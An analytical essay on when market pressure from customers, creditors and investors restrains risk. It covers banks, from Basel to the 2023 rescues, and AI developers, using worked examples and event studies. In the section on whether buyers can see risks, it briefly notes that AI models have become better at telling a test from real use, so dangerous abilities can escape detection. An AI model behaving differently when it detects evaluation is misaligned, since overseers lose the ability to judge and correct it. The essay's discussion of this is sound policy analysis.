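# Which AI risks markets restrain: why customers and investors are protected and outsiders are not

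## How markets restrained banks, and which losses they left out

Market discipline is the pressure that customers, lenders and investors put on a firm to limit its risks, since they can leave, charge more or pay less. Economists developed the idea mainly for banks, and writers on AI governance have since borrowed it. The companies that build the most capable AI systems follow largely voluntary safety standards, and firms need some pressure to keep to such standards when doing so costs them money. More than a hundred countries have adopted the Basel accords, a set of banking standards, although no treaty requires it, which seems to show that markets can supply that pressure.

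Market discipline works through counterparties, meaning anyone who has a contract with the firm and can change its terms, such as a customer, lender, shareholder or supplier. The firm can also harm outsiders, or third parties, who have no dealings with it and so have no terms to change. When a transaction harms outsiders and its price doesn't reflect that harm, economists call the harm an externality. Whether the banking precedent carries over to AI depends on how much of the restraint on banks came from counterparties, and on whether that restraint ever protected outsiders.

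### Who loses when a bank fails

Banks fund themselves mostly with other people's money. A bank with $100 billion in assets might hold $20 billion in government bonds, $40 billion in home mortgages and $40 billion in loans to companies. Its shareholders have put in $5 billion, bondholders have lent it $10 billion and depositors have left $85 billion with it. A public insurance fund guarantees deposits up to a limit, which in the United States is $250,000 per depositor at each bank. In this example, $60 billion of the deposits are under the limit and $25 billion are above it.

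The shareholders' 5 is the bank's capital, or equity. The bank lends it out with the rest of its money rather than keeping it as cash in a vault. Capital protects bondholders and depositors because the bank owes its shareholders no fixed sum, so when loans go bad, the shareholders' stake shrinks first. Bondholders take losses next, and depositors after them.

| Who funds the bank | Amount | Loss of 3 | Loss of 9 | Loss of 20 |
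|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bondholders | 10 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Uninsured depositors | 25 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Insured depositors | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 (the insurance fund pays 3.5) |

The split in the last column follows US law, which ranks all deposits equally. The insurance fund repays insured depositors in full, takes over their claims, and shares the remaining shortfall of 5 with the uninsured.

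A capital ratio is capital divided by assets, here 5%. Bank supervisors usually weight the assets by risk first. The first Basel accord, of 1988, gave rich countries' government bonds a weight of 0%, mortgages 50% and company loans 100%. The example bank then has 0 + 20 + 40 = 60 of risk-weighted assets and a ratio of 5/60, or 8.3%, just above the accord's minimum of 8%.

Shareholders alone do not protect the other layers well, because they can lose no more than they put in. Suppose the bank can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 15. On average the gamble loses 2.5. But shareholders gain 10 half the time and lose only the 5 they put in the other half, an average profit of 2.5. Bondholders have an even chance of losing the other 10. If they saw the gamble coming, they would want at least 5 in extra interest, on average, and the shareholders would no longer have a reason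 to take it. The case for market discipline in banking rests on this mechanism, which requires bondholders who can see the gamble and believe they would bear the loss.

### Why banks followed standards that no treaty imposed

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland. It has no legal authority over any bank or state. Its members agree on standards and commit to writing them into their own rules, and many non-member countries have copied them.

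The 1988 accord soon showed a weakness, because a bank could meet the capital ratio while holding the riskiest assets in each weight class, or by moving assets off its books. According to *Subordinated Debt and Bank Capital Reform*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, banks had become so good at this that the capital rules had become more a matter of compliance than of safety. One proposed remedy was to make banks issue more subordinated debt, bonds that are repaid only after a bank's other debts, so that sophisticated investors would have money at stake and a reason to watch the bank closely.

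The second accord, of 2004, took up the general idea in what it called Pillar 3. (Pillar 1 is the minimum ratio, and Pillar 2 is the supervisor's own review of each bank.) Pillar 3 requires a bank to publish its capital, its main exposures and how it measures risk, but doesn't tell creditors how to use this information. The committee expected that lenders who could compare banks would charge the riskier ones more, and that those banks would then find their risks less profitable and cut back. A third accord followed the 2008 crisis and raised the amount and quality of capital required.

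One account of why states and banks accepted the 1988 Basel accord stresses market pressure. If a bank's home supervisor ignored the accord, the bank would look weaker than its rivals, rating agencies would mark it down, and lenders would charge it more. A government that wanted its banks to borrow abroad therefore had good reason to adopt the standard. The other account stresses power. In *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors traced the accord to American legislators who faced voters angry about help for banks after the Latin American debt crisis. Tighter capital rules would satisfy these voters but put American banks at a disadvantage against thinly capitalised Japanese ones. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint standard, with the implied threat that foreign banks would have to meet it to do business in New York and London. Japan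 and the other countries then came to terms.

Beth Simmons (2001) argues in *The International Politics of Harmonization* that the dominant financial centres adopt new rules first. How other countries respond depends on how much their own firms gain by copying the rules and how much a refusal harms the centres. With capital rules, firms gained by copying because a bank below the standard looked unsound to those who traded with it.

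The two accounts explain different parts of the history. The power account fits the bargain of 1987 and 1988, when governments that had resisted a common capital ratio accepted one within months. Market pressure better explains why the standard later spread to countries with few banks in New York or London. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy Basel. On the power account, the accord was voluntary only in law, because the United States and Britain could shut foreign banks out of the most valuable markets in the world.

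### Creditors charge for risk when they expect to bear it

Economists can measure whether lenders tell safe banks from risky ones. They usually use the credit spread, which is the extra interest a borrower pays over the rate on a government bond of the same length, stated in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

Flannery and Sorescu (1996), in *Evidence of Bank Market Discipline in Subordinated Debenture Yields*, tested whether spreads on the subordinated debt of large US banks moved with each bank's risks from 1983 to 1991. Government policy changed during that period. In 1984 the authorities rescued Continental Illinois, including its creditors, and a senior regulator named 11 banks as too big to fail. By 1991 Congress had passed a law meant to make such rescues harder. Spreads showed no significant link to the risk of individual banks in the early years, but they did by the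 end. On this reading, investors could tell the banks apart all along, but did so only once they thought they might bear the losses. Charging a bank more for risk does not necessarily change what it does, and Flannery and Sorescu wrote that their evidence did not establish that market discipline can effectively control banks.

Depositors can also discipline banks. In *Do Depositors Punish Banks for Bad Behavior?*, Martinez Peria and Schmukler (2001) followed individual banks in Argentina, Chile and Mexico through the 1980s and 1990s. Depositors withdrew money from riskier banks and demanded higher interest to stay, and deposit insurance did not seem to weaken the effect. In the working-paper version, Martinez Peria and Schmukler report that even small insured depositors withdrew. The most likely explanation is that they did not trust the insurance, since the Argentine government had converted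 time deposits into long-dated bonds in 1990. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Harry Huizinga (2004) compared countries and found that generous explicit insurance did weaken discipline. Both findings make sense if depositors respond to the losses they expect, whatever the law promises them.

Bondholders charge a bank less for risk when they expect the government to repay them if it fails. If a bank has a yearly chance *p* of failing and its bondholders would then lose a fraction *L* of their money, the extra interest that covers the expected loss is about *p* × *L*. With *p* at 2% and *L* at one half, that is 100 basis points. If there is a chance *g* that the government would repay the bondholders, the extra interest falls to about *p* × *L* × (1 − *g*), or 20 basis points when *g* is 0.8. Doubling the bank's chance of failing then adds only 20 basis points, compared with 100 if they expected no rescue.

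In *The End of Market Discipline?* (2016), Acharya, Anginer and Warburton found a gap of about that size. They took unsecured bonds traded in the United States between 1990 and 2012 and measured each issuer's distance to default, which is roughly how far its assets exceed its debts, relative to how much the value of those assets swings. An improvement of one standard deviation lowered the spread by 105 basis points for mid-sized financial firms (the 50th to 60th percentile by assets), but by only 21 for the largest tenth. Size alone might explain this, since big firms borrow more easily in any industry, so the economists ran the same test on non-financial companies. The figures there were 56 for mid-sized firms and 49 for the largest. By the formula, a drop from 105 to 21 would mean that bondholders put the chance of a rescue at four in five. That estimate is crude, but the comparison with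 other industries makes it hard to attribute most of the gap to anything except expected rescue.

Other tests in the same paper support the same conclusion. The rating agency Fitch gave banks one rating that counted outside support and one that ignored it, and spreads tracked the rating that counted support. Spreads rose more at large financial firms than at small ones when Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 without a rescue, and fell more at the large firms after the rescue of Bear Stearns and the government's support programmes that year. An earlier draft of *The End of Market Discipline?* put the large institutions' funding advantage at about 28 basis points a year over 1990–2010, with a peak above 120 in 2009.

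It is less clear whether market discipline recovered after the crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave US regulators a procedure for taking over a failing giant and assigning the losses to particular creditors. In 2016 Acharya and colleagues found that its passage had not significantly changed investors' expectations of a rescue. With data to 2020, Acharya and colleagues (2022) found that from 2012 on the spreads of large financial firms were as sensitive to risk as those of small ones, and that the interventions of March and April 2020 did not bring the old gap back. *Bank rescues and bailout expectations*, which uses a different test, finds that expectations of a rescue peaked after Lehman and returned to their pre-crisis level once the Dodd-Frank reforms began. This is a weaker result, because the pre-crisis level was not zero. The later data probably deserve more weight, because regulators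 phased the reform in over years and investors needed time to believe it. If discipline did recover, it was because of a statute, and none of the very largest US banks has failed since, so regulators have not yet shown that they would impose losses on such a bank's creditors.

### Two rescues in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank with about $209 billion of assets, served technology start-ups, and more than 90% of its deposits lay above the insurance limit. Nearly all its depositors stood to lose money if it failed, which should have made market discipline unusually strong. They showed little sign of exerting it until 9 March 2023, when they withdrew $42 billion in a day. Regulators closed the bank the next day. On 12 March the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which runs the insurance fund, announced that every depositor would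 have access to all their money. They did not protect shareholders or certain unsecured creditors. The fund recovered the cost of covering the uninsured deposits through a special charge on other banks, which had had no part in the failure.

A week later the Swiss authorities arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to its rival UBS, and this time investors who had lent to the bank did lose money. They held Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which count towards a bank's capital because their terms allow the bank to write them off in a crisis. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all these bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion francs. Its shareholders, who would normally lose first, received about 3 billion francs in UBS shares. The state also took on risk. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses at Swiss Top Court* reports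 a loss guarantee of 9 billion francs and a public liquidity backstop of up to 100 billion, both of which UBS later ended.

About 3,000 bondholders went to court, and on 1 October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order. According to the court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), the event required for a write-off under the bond contracts had not occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the emergency help concerned only its liquidity. The court also found that no statute gave FINMA the power to order a write-off. It has not yet decided whether the bondholders get anything back.

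FINMA and UBS both appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, UBS partly to protect the credibility of AT1 bonds (finews.asia, *UBS to Appeal Court Ruling on Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*). The court has provisionally suspended the annulment, so the write-off stands for now, and investors have also brought claims against Switzerland in international arbitration (IISD, *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off*, 2026). In March 2026 the Federal Supreme Court refused three bondholders access to confidential exchanges between FINMA and UBS (Bloomberg Law, *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files*, 2026). In July a New York court rejected an appeal in bondholders' suit against Switzerland (Frank, *CS-Übernahme*, 2026).

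The main case over the AT1 order was still pending in late October 2026, when Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) discussed how another ruling might affect it. In that ruling, the top court upheld the government's order cancelling bonuses for senior Credit Suisse staff. The commentary treated this as support for the government's emergency policy, but the court decided the bonus case under an article of the banking law about pay at banks that receive state aid, and the AT1 order rests on other provisions.

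In each country, officials decided over a weekend who would bear the losses, with Monday's market opening in mind, and the formal ranking of claims did not decide it. A depositor who watched the Californian case would conclude that large uninsured deposits are fairly safe, while the Swiss case would lead a buyer of AT1 bonds to demand more interest or stay away, at least until the Supreme Court rules.

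### The damage that no creditor priced

Even if rescues never happened and creditors knew everything about the bank, they would charge only for their own losses. Say the example bank has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. Its failure would cost its creditors 10 and cost people who never dealt with the bank another 50, through firms that lose their credit lines, workers those firms lay off, and other banks that suffer runs. Creditors charge 2% of 10, or 0.2 a year, while the full expected cost is 2% of 60, or 1.2, so the bank pays a sixth of the expected cost it creates. Better disclosure would not make creditors charge for the rest, because they already know about those losses and don't bear them. A lender who added the other 1.0 to its price out of concern for outsiders would lose the business to one who did not.

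Real banking crises do similar or greater damage to outsiders. In its 2010 assessment of stronger capital standards, the Basel Committee gathered the available estimates of the cumulative loss from a banking crisis, and the median was 63% of one year's national output. Such estimates vary widely with the assumed length of the slump, but even the lower ones far exceed bondholders' losses.

Creditors can also add to the harm while they protect themselves. A depositor who withdraws early avoids a loss but leaves a weaker bank to those who stay. According to its supervisors, Credit Suisse still met its capital and liquidity requirements on 15 March 2023, but by the end of the month it had drawn 168 billion francs of liquidity support, since repaid in full, as cash.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* recounts. Damage to outsiders also pushes governments to rescue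 banks, so the more damage a failure would do, the more people who have contracts with the bank can expect a rescue and the less they need to worry.

Capital minimums are mandatory because a bank and its creditors, left to bargain, would choose the amount that suits them, which is less than the public would want. Switzerland is now debating how much capital UBS should hold. trend's *UBS Fortschritte beim Abwicklungsplan 2025* describes a parliamentary committee's proposal that UBS back 90% of the value of its foreign subsidiaries with core capital, double the present share. UBS objects that it would fall behind its competitors. Moneycab's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS* describes the preferred strategy for rescuing a failing UBS, which puts the losses on holders of the bank's capital instruments and of bonds issued for that purpose. In FINMA's view, the strategy still needs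 a large public liquidity backstop. Proposals that AI developers hold capital reserves use the same reasoning.

The premise that market pressure restrained banks because creditors bore the losses is partly right. Creditors charged for risk when they expected to bear the losses, and charged much less when they did not. Outsiders benefited to the extent that a bank's failure hurts both its lenders and the wider economy, because anything lenders did to make failure less likely then helped everyone. Nobody charged banks for the losses outsiders would bear. If a bank could have done outsiders the same damage and still repaid its debts, its lenders' caution would not have protected them.

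## Five questions that show whether the market will restrain an AI risk

As with banks, whether the market restrains an AI developer, the company that builds a model, depends on who bears the losses. A developer creates many risks at once, and they fall on different people, so the same market can restrain one of them and ignore another. To judge a particular risk, one can ask:

1. Who loses if it goes wrong?
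2. Do they trade with the developer?
3. Can they see the risk beforehand?
4. Can they leave, or demand better terms, at a cost the developer notices?
5. If not, does law, insurance or public reaction bring the loss back to the developer, and how much of it?

Market discipline works directly when the people who would bear the losses do business with the developer, can see the risk and can act on it. If any of these conditions fails, the market can restrain the risk only through the indirect routes in the last question.

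Crockett (2001) gave a similar list for banking in *Market discipline and financial stability*, a speech he made as head of the Bank for International Settlements. For market discipline to work fully, he said, investors need enough information, the ability to interpret it, the right incentives and a means of acting on it. Crockett was thinking of people with money at stake in the financial system. With AI, one first has to establish whether the people at risk deal with the firm at all.

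### Who loses, and do they trade with the developer?

One can answer this by comparing the victims of past incidents, or the likely victims of a future one, with the people who pay the developer. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of the responses to 1,060 AI incidents, distinguishes people harmed while using a system as intended from people harmed by a system they never used. That distinction is close, but not identical, to the one between counterparties and outsiders. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. The sites depend on Google but pay nothing for their place in its results, so they have no payments to withhold.

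Many victims are also one or two contracts away from the developer. Companies called deployers use its models in their own products or work. When a travel agency's chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the traveller can leave the agency, but only the agency can leave the developer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models such a market, in which the developer bears none of the accident costs and earns a return on safety only through deployers' access fees. The developer may then invest too little in safety because the fees do not fully reward it for the benefits to others. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

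A wrong answer here comes to light when claims arrive from people whom neither the developer nor any of its deployers ever served.

### Can they see the risk beforehand?

A customer can discover some risks by trying the product. A company that wants software to read invoices can run it on 500 old ones and count the mistakes. But a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses would show up in only about one in twenty such trials, so for rare failures customers have to rely on what others publish, such as independent audits, test results and incident reports. Even better evidence is that customers or insurers already give one developer worse terms than another before anything has gone wrong.

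The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, describes how developers keep from buyers much of what they know about a model's training data, safety problems and internal test results. Developers don't know everything about their models either, because models have become better at telling a test from real use and a dangerous ability can go undetected until after release.

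Investors can learn from company filings which kinds of risk a company admits to, but very little about how often those risks have come true. In the United States, listed companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had filed before and after each one. In 845 cases, the company named that kind of risk both before and after the incident. It left the passage unchanged in 45% of these cases and reworded it without adding anything about the risk in 44%. Companies reported fewer than 2% of all the incidents themselves.

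People can also misjudge a risk they think they understand. Crockett observed that investors are fairly good at comparing borrowers but bad at judging a danger common to all of them. Credit spreads and other gauges of risk tend to be lowest near the peak of a boom, when the risk later proves to have been greatest. Customers may likewise rank AI models fairly well by error rate and still miss a weakness that every model shares. The sign of this mistake is a long calm followed by a rush to get out, as in the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

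### Can they leave at a cost the developer notices?

A customer with several AI suppliers can punish one of them by sending it less work, which a survey that counts switches would not pick up. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11% of teams changed their AI provider in a year. Over roughly the same period, though, the share of large companies using three or more families of models rose from 68% to 81%. JPMorgan built an internal system for more than 200,000 employees so that it could move between outside models. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps also commonly use several models at once.

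Customers who switch models still have to rebuild links to other software, rewrite the instructions they have tuned to one model and test everything again. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. From May to September 2025, closed models, which customers can use only on their developers' terms, kept about 80% of the traffic, although open models cost a fraction of the price and performed about 90% as well. But at least one start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic to a cheaper model. *State of AI* (2026), which also studies OpenRouter, concludes that users will pay more for a model that is clearly better or that they trust more.

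These figures concern price and quality, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. They suggest that a developer could charge for reliability if customers could see it, but people who accept a much higher price to keep a capable model might also accept some risk. Renewal rates, discounts and contract terms in the months after an incident would be more direct evidence. If customers complain but revenue and prices hold steady, the customers either could not leave or did not care enough to. The firm's size also matters, because an account worth $1 million a year is a large part of a start-up's income but a negligible part of Alphabet's.

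### Does the loss come back another way?

Outsiders can sue or complain to a regulator even though they have no contract to cancel, and bad publicity can drive away customers who were never at risk. Settlements, fines, insurance terms and falls in the share price show how much of outsiders' losses the company ends up bearing.

Companies' disclosures to investors are a rough guide to which harms they expect to pay for. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had named the relevant kind of risk, before or just after the event, for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security holes. They had done so for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, surveillance and damage to the news media. The figure for discrimination and invasion of privacy was somewhat under half. Victims of discrimination or privacy invasion are identifiable people who can bring a claim,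 while people exposed to more disinformation usually can't.

Companies left 42% of fraud incidents out of their filings, though one might expect fraud to hurt the company. In most of these cases, someone had misused the AI system, for instance to run scam advertisements with faked videos on Facebook. The victims bore the loss, and the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

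The share of the loss that falls back on the company can also change. In November 2021 Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Before 2024, companies failed to name the relevant risk in 85% of incidents involving discriminatory or toxic content that demeaned a group, compared with 3% since then. For harms to society at large, the figure hardly moved, from 99% to 96%.

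Filings are imperfect evidence of cost. The researchers counted a single general sentence about a kind of risk as a match, so the 67% is a high estimate. Five companies account for three-quarters of the incidents, and at firms of that size even a serious harm may be too small to count as important to investors. The sample also leaves out private developers, including OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. None of this easily explains the gap between 67% and 2%, which was nearly as wide when the researchers compared the two kinds of harm within the same companies.

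*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) links the returns on US shares to 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025. For one category of risk, the shares most exposed to the news earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least exposed, after adjustment for other factors. Results differed across categories. Investors evidently notice some AI risks, but the study cannot show that they penalize companies for the harm they cause, because a share can also move with such news when the company is a likely victim.

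An estimate of how much the market will restrain a risk may be too high if a developer pays the costs of an incident and carries on as before because those costs were small compared with what it earned from the risky product.

### The share returned, and two worked cases

The *share returned*, written *s*, is the fraction of a total loss, from 0 to 1, that the developer ends up bearing through refunds, lost sales, damages, fines, higher insurance premiums or any other route. Suppose a safety measure costs *C* and lowers the chance of an accident by Δ*p*, and the accident would do total harm *L*. The measure then prevents expected harm of Δ*p* × *L*. Society gains if *C* is below that amount, but the developer gains only if *C* is below *s* × Δ*p* × *L*.

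The figures in the table are invented. In the first case, a developer can pay for extra testing that makes costly errors in its customers' work less likely. In the second, it can pay for safeguards against misuse (harm done by a person who uses the system as a tool), in this case a very large cyberattack.

| | Customer errors | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the measure (*C*) | $50M | $50M |
| Fall in the chance of an accident (Δ*p*) | 5 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
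| Total harm (*L*) | $2B | $500B |
| Expected harm prevented (Δ*p* × *L*) | $100M | $500M |
| Share returned (*s*) | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Developer's gain before cost (*s* × Δ*p* × *L*) | $90M | $10M |
| Does the developer buy it? | Yes | No |

The safeguard against misuse is worth five times as much to society as the extra testing, but the developer turns it down. A developer buys only measures that prevent at least 1/*s* dollars of expected harm per dollar spent. That threshold is $1.11 for the customer errors and $50 for the misuse. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same argument about models that make hacking easier. Most of the cost falls on the victims, and developers do not fully count it when they decide what to release.

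Setting *C* equal to *s* × Δ*p* × *L* gives the lowest share of the loss at which the developer would buy each measure. For the customer errors it is 0.5, so the estimate of 0.9 could be much too high without changing the result. For the misuse it is 0.1, because the safeguard costs little relative to the expected loss it prevents. But a tenth of the $500 billion loss is $50 billion, and a developer worth less than that could not bear that share.

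When a measure reduces several risks, the developer adds up what it saves on each. If the $50 million of testing also made misuse less likely by 0.1 points, outsiders would get $500 million worth of protection that the developer had bought for its customers' sake. Outsiders benefited from lenders' caution about bank failures in the same way. This overlap gives the developer no reason to add safeguards that customers have no use for, and some safeguards annoy customers, for instance by refusing legitimate requests. The sales lost that way are part of *C*.

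### The same idea in a model of AI agents

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach a similar result for deployers that run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A deployer chooses how many agents to run and how much to spend on checking their work. The harm grows with the number of agents, the share of their work that nobody checks and the share that departs from what people wanted. The deployer's profit is its revenue minus the cost of checking and computing, minus this harm multiplied by ℓ, the amount that each unit of harmful work costs the deployer. The economists call ℓ the "priced liability wedge".

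Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, a tenth of their work goes wrong, and nobody checks 40% of it. That leaves 400 agents' worth of bad, unchecked work. For $10 million, the company can halve the unchecked share, which removes 200 of those units. If the company's loss per unit, ℓ, is $100,000, the extra checking saves $20 million and the company pays for it, but if ℓ is $5,000, it saves only $1 million and the company doesn't. If the full harm is $200,000 per unit, the shares returned to the company in these two cases are 0.5 and 0.025. As ℓ approaches zero, spending on checks falls to the minimum feasible.

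A variant of the model represents the part of the social cost that each deployer bears as a fraction from 0 to 1, which is very nearly the share returned. In this variant, a company that checks its agents also produces tools and knowledge that others can use, so each company has a further reason to leave the checking to others.

Catalini and colleagues leave the full formal treatment to a later version and do not estimate ℓ. Their model also uses a single ℓ for all the harm that a deployer's agents do, which matters more when judging a particular risk. A company will hear within weeks if its agents overcharge its own customers, but it may never hear if they slowly weaken the security of other people's computers. An average of the two would describe neither case well. The five questions are a way to estimate ℓ separately for each harm.

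### Diffuse, delayed and hard to trace

Bengio and colleagues say a company has less reason to prevent a harm that is spread over many people, appears late, or cannot be traced to its source. Each of these features lowers *s*, the share of the harm returned to the company, and their effects multiply.

Another example, also with invented numbers, is a harm to outsiders spread so thinly that only victims with half the total loss bother to claim. Since several companies' models could have caused it, the victims can prove the link to this developer for only a fifth of what they claim, and the courts award 80% of that. The share returned is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.08. If the harm also takes 15 years to surface, a developer that expects to earn 10% a year on its money counts the bill at about a quarter of its size. This lowers the share to about 0.02, the figure in the misuse case, if the public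 counts the harm in full. No single step is extreme, but raising only one factor does not help much. Perfect tracing, for example, would raise the share from 0.02 to about 0.1.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of intimate imagery made with AI without the subject's consent, where the victims bear psychological and social costs that the price of the product leaves out. The example also shows that the three features need not occur together, because the harm to each victim is concentrated and immediate. The developer still avoids the cost because the victim never dealt with the developer and may not know whose model the perpetrator used. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether existing liability law can cope with such cases, because responsibility is divided among the developer, the companies that build on its model and the person who used it.

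They also warn that a developer which delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. This raises *C*, the other side of the comparison, and can undo market discipline even where nearly the whole loss returns to the developer. Suppose the $50 million of testing against customer errors also delays a release, and a faster rival takes $60 million of profit in the meantime. The testing now costs the developer $110 million and saves it $90 million, so the developer skips it. The cost to society is still roughly $50 million, since the rival gains most of what the developer loses, and the testing would still prevent $100 million of harm.

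## What happened to firms that harmed customers and firms that harmed outsiders

The worked examples above used invented values for the fraction of a loss that falls back on the developer. For companies with listed shares, economists can estimate what misconduct cost the firm from the fall in its share price. Investors who expect a scandal to bring fines or drive customers away pay less for the shares as soon as they hear of it, so the fall is a forecast of the total cost by people with money at stake.

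### How an event study isolates reputational loss

An event study measures how far a share price moved around an announcement beyond what the whole market's movement explains. The researcher takes about a year of daily prices from before the announcement and works out how the share usually moves with the market. For any given day,

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the number of percentage points the share price tends to move when the market moves by one point, and α is the share's average return when the market doesn't move. If α is zero and β is 1.2, a 1% fall in the market would normally come with a 1.2% fall in the share price. If the share price falls 4% that day because a regulator fined the company, the abnormal return is −2.8%. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over a few days, in case the news leaked or investors were slow to react.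 They then average over many companies, because any one share price may have moved for an unrelated reason, such as a lost contract.

Part of the fall only reflects money the company must now pay out. Reputational loss is the remainder:

reputational loss = fall in value − fines − compensation

It is an estimate of the profit the firm will lose because customers buy less, lenders charge more or suppliers ask for stricter terms. Researchers calculate it by subtraction, so it also includes anything they failed to subtract.

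### British firms that regulators punished

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) applied the method in Britain, where the price falls were unusually easy to measure at the time. In the United States, news of a case usually comes out in stages, often over years, as regulators investigate, bring charges and settle, and shareholders sue. Economists then have to add up several price falls and guess what investors knew in between. Until early 2011, Britain's Financial Services Authority, then the main financial regulator, and the London Stock Exchange normally kept quiet until an investigation was over, then announced the offence and the penalty together. Because shareholders also hardly ever sued, investors learned nearly everything on one day.

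The economists started with all 341 enforcement announcements from 2001 to January 2011 and excluded cases against individuals and unlisted firms, which left 83. They then cut these to 40 by removing 28 in which the news had come out early, 7 in which nobody yet knew the amount of compensation, 3 in which the firm had changed hands and 5 that coincided with other news about the company.

In 26 of these cases, the firm had harmed its customers or investors ("second parties", in the paper's terms). The most common offences were mis-selling financial products and telling the stock market important news too late. In the other 14, the firm had harmed outsiders ("third parties"). Seven of these firms had failed to report share trades properly, and four had neglected their checks against money laundering.

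From the day before the announcement to the day after, shares in firms that had harmed customers or investors fell by 2.62% more than the market explained. Shares in firms that had harmed outsiders rose by 0.24%, which is too little to tell from chance. Differences in penalties cannot account for this, because fines were on average higher for harm to outsiders, at 0.19% of the firm's value against 0.13%. Applied to a firm worth £1 billion, the averages come to:

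| | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Change in value over three days | −£26.2M | +£2.4M |
| Fine | £1.3M | £1.9M |
| Compensation | £1.8M | £0 |
| Reputational loss | £23.1M | None (a gain of £4.3M, not statistically significant) |

A firm that harmed outsiders lost at most its fine, so its share returned was the fine divided by the harm, and no market reaction raised it. The firm that harmed its customers lost more than eight times what the regulator made it pay. The pound figures are only illustrative, since the median firm in the sample was worth about £19 billion and larger firms tended to lose a smaller percentage.

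Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss averaged 1.41% of the firm's value. Armour and colleagues describe this as nearly nine times the fines. Based on their averages, it was about five times the fines and compensation combined.

Lost profits probably explain little of the fall. A firm that has to stop mis-selling a product also loses the profit it made that way, so Armour and colleagues compared offences that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with offences that did not, such as poor protection of customers' data. The reputational loss was no larger for the profitable offences.

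They also adjusted for the size of the firm and of the payment, whether the firm was a financial company, and whether the announcement came after June 2007, their date for the start of the financial crisis. Harming customers or investors then cost firms 1.5 percentage points more than harming outsiders, down from 2.8 without these adjustments. The difference was still statistically significant.

### Why harm to outsiders leaves a firm's terms unchanged

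In December 2002 the regulator fined Abbey Life, a subsidiary of the bank Lloyds, £1 million for mis-selling mortgage endowment policies, and the company faced £140 million in compensation. People considering its policies now knew more about what they might get. The same month, Royal Bank of Scotland paid a £750,000 fine for breaking money-laundering rules. Its savers still had the same accounts at the same interest rates, so the offence gave them no reason to ask for better terms.

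*Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an early study of polluters, gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream bear the damage, but they don't buy metal plating, so they can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. The company's customers could, but the plating is as good as it was, and a customer who switched suppliers in protest would pay the cost of switching for the fishermen's benefit.

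Markets may still punish firms that harm outsiders. Customers may care about strangers, and a town may reject a polluter's next plant because of an earlier spill. Customers can also learn about their own risk from harm to outsiders. If a company has falsified its pollution records, a buyer may reasonably doubt its quality tests. These reactions are plausible, but whether they are large enough to matter has to be measured.

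### Polluters and accounting frauds in the United States

The reputational penalties for pollution seem to have been small. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost a statistically significant part of their market value when news of a violation broke, but that the loss was about as large as the legal penalties.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, describes a sample of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with known penalties for 148. Those penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's value, compared with an average loss in share value of 0.62%. After the economists left out cases that first came to light at settlement, about a fifth of the loss remained as a possible reputational cost, which was not distinguishable from zero. Share prices fell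 further when the eventual fine or damage award was larger, but the type of harm made no difference, so investors seem to have been estimating the company's legal bill.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the same period and got the same result. When they ran it on more recent violations, share prices fell by less than before, and the reputational part of the loss was again insignificant. Average penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market value. If legal penalties are nearly all that firms lose by harming outsiders, their incentive to avoid that harm weakens whenever fines grow more slowly than firms do. Wehrly had worked on the original study, so the replication is not fully independent. But if public concern about the environment had created a reputational penalty, it would probably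 show up in the newer data.

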